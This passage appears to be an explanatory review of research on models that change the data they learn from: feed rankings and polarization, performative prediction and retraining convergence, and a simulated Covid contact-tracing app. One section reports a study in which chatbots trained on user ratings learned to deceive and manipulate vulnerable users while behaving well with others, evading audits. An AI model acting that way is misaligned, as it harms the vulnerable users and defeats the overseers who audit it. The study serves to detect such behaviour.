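If platforms benefit from polarized users, we might expect rankings that reduce polarization to reduce usage too. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The result for X is some evidence against the idea that X depends on polarization to hold its users' attention. This evidence is indirect and not decisive, since the new rankings changed much else about the feeds, and polarized users aren't necessarily predictable.

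There is even less evidence about whether feeds drive users away. Gauthier and colleagues admitted only people who used X at least several times a month, and Stray and colleagues also recruited existing users of the platforms. Both samples therefore missed anyone a feed had already driven away.

### Chatbots that learn from their users' approval

If a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the chatbot might alter the people who grade it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings.

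Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to catch. If an auditor read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none involved a vulnerable user. Average ratings would not reveal the manipulation either, because the manipulated users are satisfied.

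This experiment shows what a model can learn from this kind of feedback, but its simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so it doesn't show how many real people would respond the same way. It also doesn't establish that the models altered anyone's lasting preferences, because a model can get a good rating by finding a weakness that a user already has. This is closer to gaming the feedback than to ADS, though it could become both if a user came back every day and grew more dependent on the model's approval.

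In the unit tests, influence was rewarded only a step later, but a chatbot user who rates a conversation right after being flattered rewards the flattery at once. Making the chatbot myopic would therefore not hide the incentive. Having paid annotators rate other people's conversations would probably help more, because the person influenced would no longer be the one giving the reward. Context swapping similarly separates a learner from the environment it has changed. Annotators can still be misled by a convincing false answer, but flattery aimed at someone else should influence them less.

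## How can a model be deployed safely when it alters the data it is retrained on?

Companies typically retrain recommenders and chatbots on data collected while an earlier version was in use, and those data partly reflect how that version affected its users. Iterative retraining is the usual response to distributional shift of any kind. But if the model itself causes the shift, each new version changes the data again, and the process may never settle, or may settle in a bad state.

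### Predictions that come true once people hear them

The problem is older than machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because people would act on any authoritative forecast and change the outcome. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that forecasters can account for this effect. Suppose a party would win 30% of the vote if the published forecast were 0%, and each point added to the forecast raises its vote by 0.4 points. A forecast of 50% then comes true, because 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50. Such a forecast always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

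Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. They replace the fixed distribution in the standard formula for risk with D(θ), the distribution that arises once people use a model with parameters θ. The expected loss on that distribution is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[L(f(x; θ), y)], where (x, y) comes from D(θ)

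A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model induces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data that it induces, and a model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. When predictions don't affect the data, the same model is both stable and optimal.

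A developer can check for stability by collecting fresh data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to check because the data from one model don't reveal what data another would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them even if a better model exists. In the simulated news site, the audience often collapsed to a single type of user, and retraining on data from that audience might not change the recommender.

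### When retraining converges

Retraining can make a model's predictions cycle instead of settling. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 otherwise. Each retrained model predicts the last outcome, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app's predictions might alternate in a similar way if drivers always avoided the road it expected to be busy.

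Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss curves upward in the parameters by at least a fixed amount γ, a property known as strong convexity.
- Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β, and the slope varies just as smoothly with the parameters.
- Moving the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε on average, and ε is smaller than γ/β.

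Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 1/2, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth of its original value. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. With a linear loss, for example, it can jump between two extremes forever, no matter how weakly the data respond to the model.

Neural networks don't meet the first condition, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later results that partly address this problem. Mofakhami and co-authors measure how the data respond to a model's predictions rather than to its parameters, which allows weaker assumptions about the loss. Bertrand and co-authors prove that generative models trained partly on their own output converge if the share of generated data is small enough.

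Retraining can converge to an undesirable result. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The forecast may then be accurate and persist through every retraining, while the borrower is worse off. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

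### A lower loss through steering

One might hope to avoid bad stable models by minimizing performative risk directly, since it counts the model's influence. A small example illustrates why this can make matters worse. A model predicts a single number p between 0 and 1. The outcomes always average 0, but their variance is 1 − p, so a higher prediction makes them more uniform. The expected squared error is p² + (1 − p):

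| Prediction p | Error from missing the average, p² | Variance of outcomes, 1 − p | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary retraining reaches p = 0 and stays there, because 0 is the best prediction whatever the variance. The performative optimum is p = 1/2, which has a lower loss even though it is half a unit from the average. Predicting 1/2 would give a loss of 5/4 on the data that p = 0 produces, so it does better only because deploying it halves the variance.

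Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two effects learning and steering. Learning lowers the loss on existing data, and steering moves the data to where the loss is lower. In the example, going from 0 to 1/2 raises the loss on existing data by 1/4, but steering then lowers the loss by 1/2.

The supervised unit test in the 2020 paper on ADS works similarly, since a prediction above 0.5 removes variance from a later outcome. Krueger and colleagues count a learner that makes such predictions as a failure, but it would score well on performative risk. Their paper does not cite the theory of performative prediction, but the comparison suggests that the two approaches can conflict. Ordinary retraining tends to hide the incentive to steer because it treats the current data as fixed, while minimizing performative risk makes steering part of the objective. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026)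 describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the distribution they induce, and either method can produce such a model.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, analyse the effect for outcomes that either happen or don't. One of their examples is a drug trial in which a placebo effect makes favourable forecasts partly self-fulfilling. Suppose a drug would help 60% of patients anyway, and the share it does help is a weighted average of that figure (0.7) and the forecast (0.3). An honest forecast of 60% comes true. But by their formulas, the forecast with the lowest performative risk is 67.5%, and 62.25% of patients then benefit. That forecast is more than five points too high, yet its expected loss is about 0.238, compared with 0.240 for the honest one, because results further from 50% are less uncertain.

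Optimizing for performative risk doesn't always increase a model's side effects. In the one-step version of the model by Tsoy and colleagues, the optimal forecast disturbs the outcome less than a naive one if people react against the forecast, as drivers do when they crowd onto a road that an app describes as clear.

The gain from steering also shrinks quickly as the model's influence on the data weakens. If the variance in the table's example were 1 − 0.1p, the optimum would be p = 0.05, with a loss of 0.9975 instead of 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal models are close together when this influence is weak. In that case, a developer who is unsure whether steering would be harmful can choose a stable model and lose little accuracy.

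### Contact tracing in a simulated city

Maharaj's practical example is Covid-19 contact tracing, where the designers want the model to change the data by preventing infections. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives medical prediction as an example of forecasting meant to influence the outcome, because a timely warning may prevent the illness.

Most contact-tracing apps at the time used binary tracing, which tells every recent contact of a person who tests positive to quarantine. These warnings often come late, because people can infect others before they have symptoms or a test result. Maharaj, Yoshua Bengio, Prateek Gupta and others proposed an app that estimates how infectious its user has been on each recent day. It bases the estimate on reported symptoms, medical conditions, test results and messages from the phones of people the user has met. It then recommends a level of caution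 and sends the user's contacts a risk estimate, rounded to one of 16 levels for privacy.

Training such a predictor requires examples of how infectious people really were, which nobody could collect from phones on a large scale, so the team used a simulator. *COVI-AgentSim* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an agent-based model, which simulates each person separately, and the epidemic arises from their encounters. Each simulated person has an age, a household, a medical history and places to visit. The virus can pass between people who spend at least 15 minutes within two metres of each other. In the simulation, a test taken four days after infection misses 67% of cases, and people sometimes ignore advice or misreport symptoms. Gupta and colleagues calibrated the simulator to case and hospitalization data from Montreal.

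The simulator also models a basic weakness of tracing apps, which capture a contact only if both people have the app. The share of contacts captured is therefore roughly the square of the adoption rate. At 60% adoption an app captures about 36% of contacts, and at 30% only about 9%.

The team trained the predictor on 200 simulated epidemics and kept 40 more for validation. In the simulations that produced the first training data, the apps were given each person's true infectiousness with some random error added. Apps that accurate might end an outbreak early, so the training data would include few of the larger epidemics that occur with less accurate apps. Once in use, the predictor would also receive messages based on the estimates of other copies of itself, and the errors in those estimates would differ from the errors in its training data. Deploying the predictor therefore causes what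 Maharaj calls ADS.

Iterative retraining was the team's response:

1. Run epidemics with the nearly perfect apps, and train the predictor on the results.
2. Install the trained predictor in the simulated apps and run new epidemics.
3. Train the predictor further on the new data, then go back to step 2.

This resembles the process that Perdomo and colleagues analyse, but the early versions make their mistakes on simulated people. Each round of training also treats its data as fixed, so the training loss does not reward the predictor for making infections easier to predict. Because the predictor is a neural network, the convergence theorem does not apply, and only experiments can show whether retraining helps.

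The team measured how much each method lowered the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, at a given level of social contact. They simulated 3,000 people over 50 days, with 60% using the app. At contact levels where R was close to 1, binary tracing lowered R by 12% compared with no tracing. Two versions of the predictor, built on different neural networks, lowered it by 25% and 31%. Both also produced far fewer quarantine recommendations for healthy people than binary tracing did.

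In several comparisons, the team chose a level of contact at which R would be about 1.2 without tracing. An epidemic shrinks only when R is below 1, so tracing would have to reduce R by about 17%. If the percentages also apply here, either version of the predictor would bring R below 1, but binary tracing would not.

With retraining, the simpler network, Deep Sets, improved over three rounds, while the more flexible Set Transformer stopped improving at the second. The team suspects that the Set Transformer was overfitting, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training data. They chose three rounds as a compromise between performance and the amount of computation needed.

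The app never went into public use, so all of this evidence comes from simulation. Maharaj describes the work as an initial study and calls for a randomized controlled trial next.

### How far to trust a sandbox

COVI-AgentSim is also Maharaj's main example of sandboxing. It let the team find and reduce a feedback problem without risking anyone's health or privacy.

However, the team used the same simulator to train and test the predictor, so good results can't reveal mistakes in the simulator. The team varied adoption, social distancing and people's willingness to follow advice across the training epidemics. This guards against a wrong value for one of those settings, but not against a mechanism that the simulator leaves out. For example, simulated people ignore advice at preset rates, whereas real users might stop trusting an app after several false alarms. That loss of trust would be another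 form of ADS, and it wouldn't show up in the sandbox. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and co-authors on this kind of lost trust.

Maharaj concedes much of this, reporting that all the tracing methods were fairly sensitive to the adoption rate and accepting that simulation alone cannot settle how people will behave. Maharaj also criticizes iterative retraining for using data inefficiently, since every round requires new training. The machine-learning experiments took about 250 days of GPU time. Maharaj would prefer methods that adapt to a shift as it happens, although a model that adapts continuously would be harder to test in advance.

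Once a model is in use, developers can also estimate its influence from real data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that records each prediction and treats it as an additional input when modelling the outcome. It is hard to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts it was based on. If a hospital's risk score depends only on a patient's records, then patients with identical records always get identical scores, and developers can't observe what a different score would have done. Adding some randomness to the predictions can solve this, but it means deliberately altering some people's predictions, which is easier to justify for film recommendations than for medical care.

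### Auditors, affected people and regulators

Maharaj suggests that outside auditors could use unit tests to look for unwanted behaviour and sandboxes to find out when a method becomes dangerous. Maharaj acknowledges that unit tests take expertise to design and do not exist for many kinds of harm. Auditors might also lack the access they need. An outer loop can change the result of a test, so they would have to examine the company's whole training procedure as well as the finished model.

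Maharaj also wants developers to involve a wider range of people earlier in the design and to explain technical results better to non-experts. Epidemiologists, doctors and public health specialists advised the tracing project, but some of its questions were not for experts alone. A better predictor allows fewer infections for the same amount of freedom, or more freedom for the same number of infections. It can't determine which a society should choose, and the thesis calls that a social choice. A café owner and someone with a serious lung disease might choose differently.

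The people affected are harder to consult when the harm is slow and spread across a population. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which Maharaj co-authored, discusses such harms in systems that act with less human direction. It associates greater agency with underspecification, acting without a human in between, pursuing a measurable goal, and planning over a long period. Citing the 2020 ADS paper, it says that even a simple predictor can become more agentic if its training leads it to pursue influence over its users.

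One of their examples is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. A single recommendation may not look alarming, and the tenants are not the algorithm's customers. If landlords follow its advice, the recommended rents become part of the market data used for later recommendations. Retraining on that data could make the higher rents look normal.

Chan and colleagues advise against treating a clean result from testing such systems before release as proof of safety, because small studies and simulations will almost certainly miss some of what happens at full scale. They would treat a possible harm found in simulation as a reason to investigate further. They also discuss regulation, including an agency that would approve algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and a ban on highly agentic systems in sectors such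 as finance and health care. These measures could restrain a company that has commercial reasons to ignore its own test results, but regulators would still need tests good enough to base a decision on.

Purely technical remedies also leave out social factors such as market structure, which performative prediction can partly describe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data. This power limits how much the firm can gain by steering. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalization increases it, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. Competition might therefore reduce the incentive to steer without anyone having to detect steering inside a model. But real platforms are seldom interchangeable, and if competing landlords all take advice from one algorithm, its influence could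 still grow.
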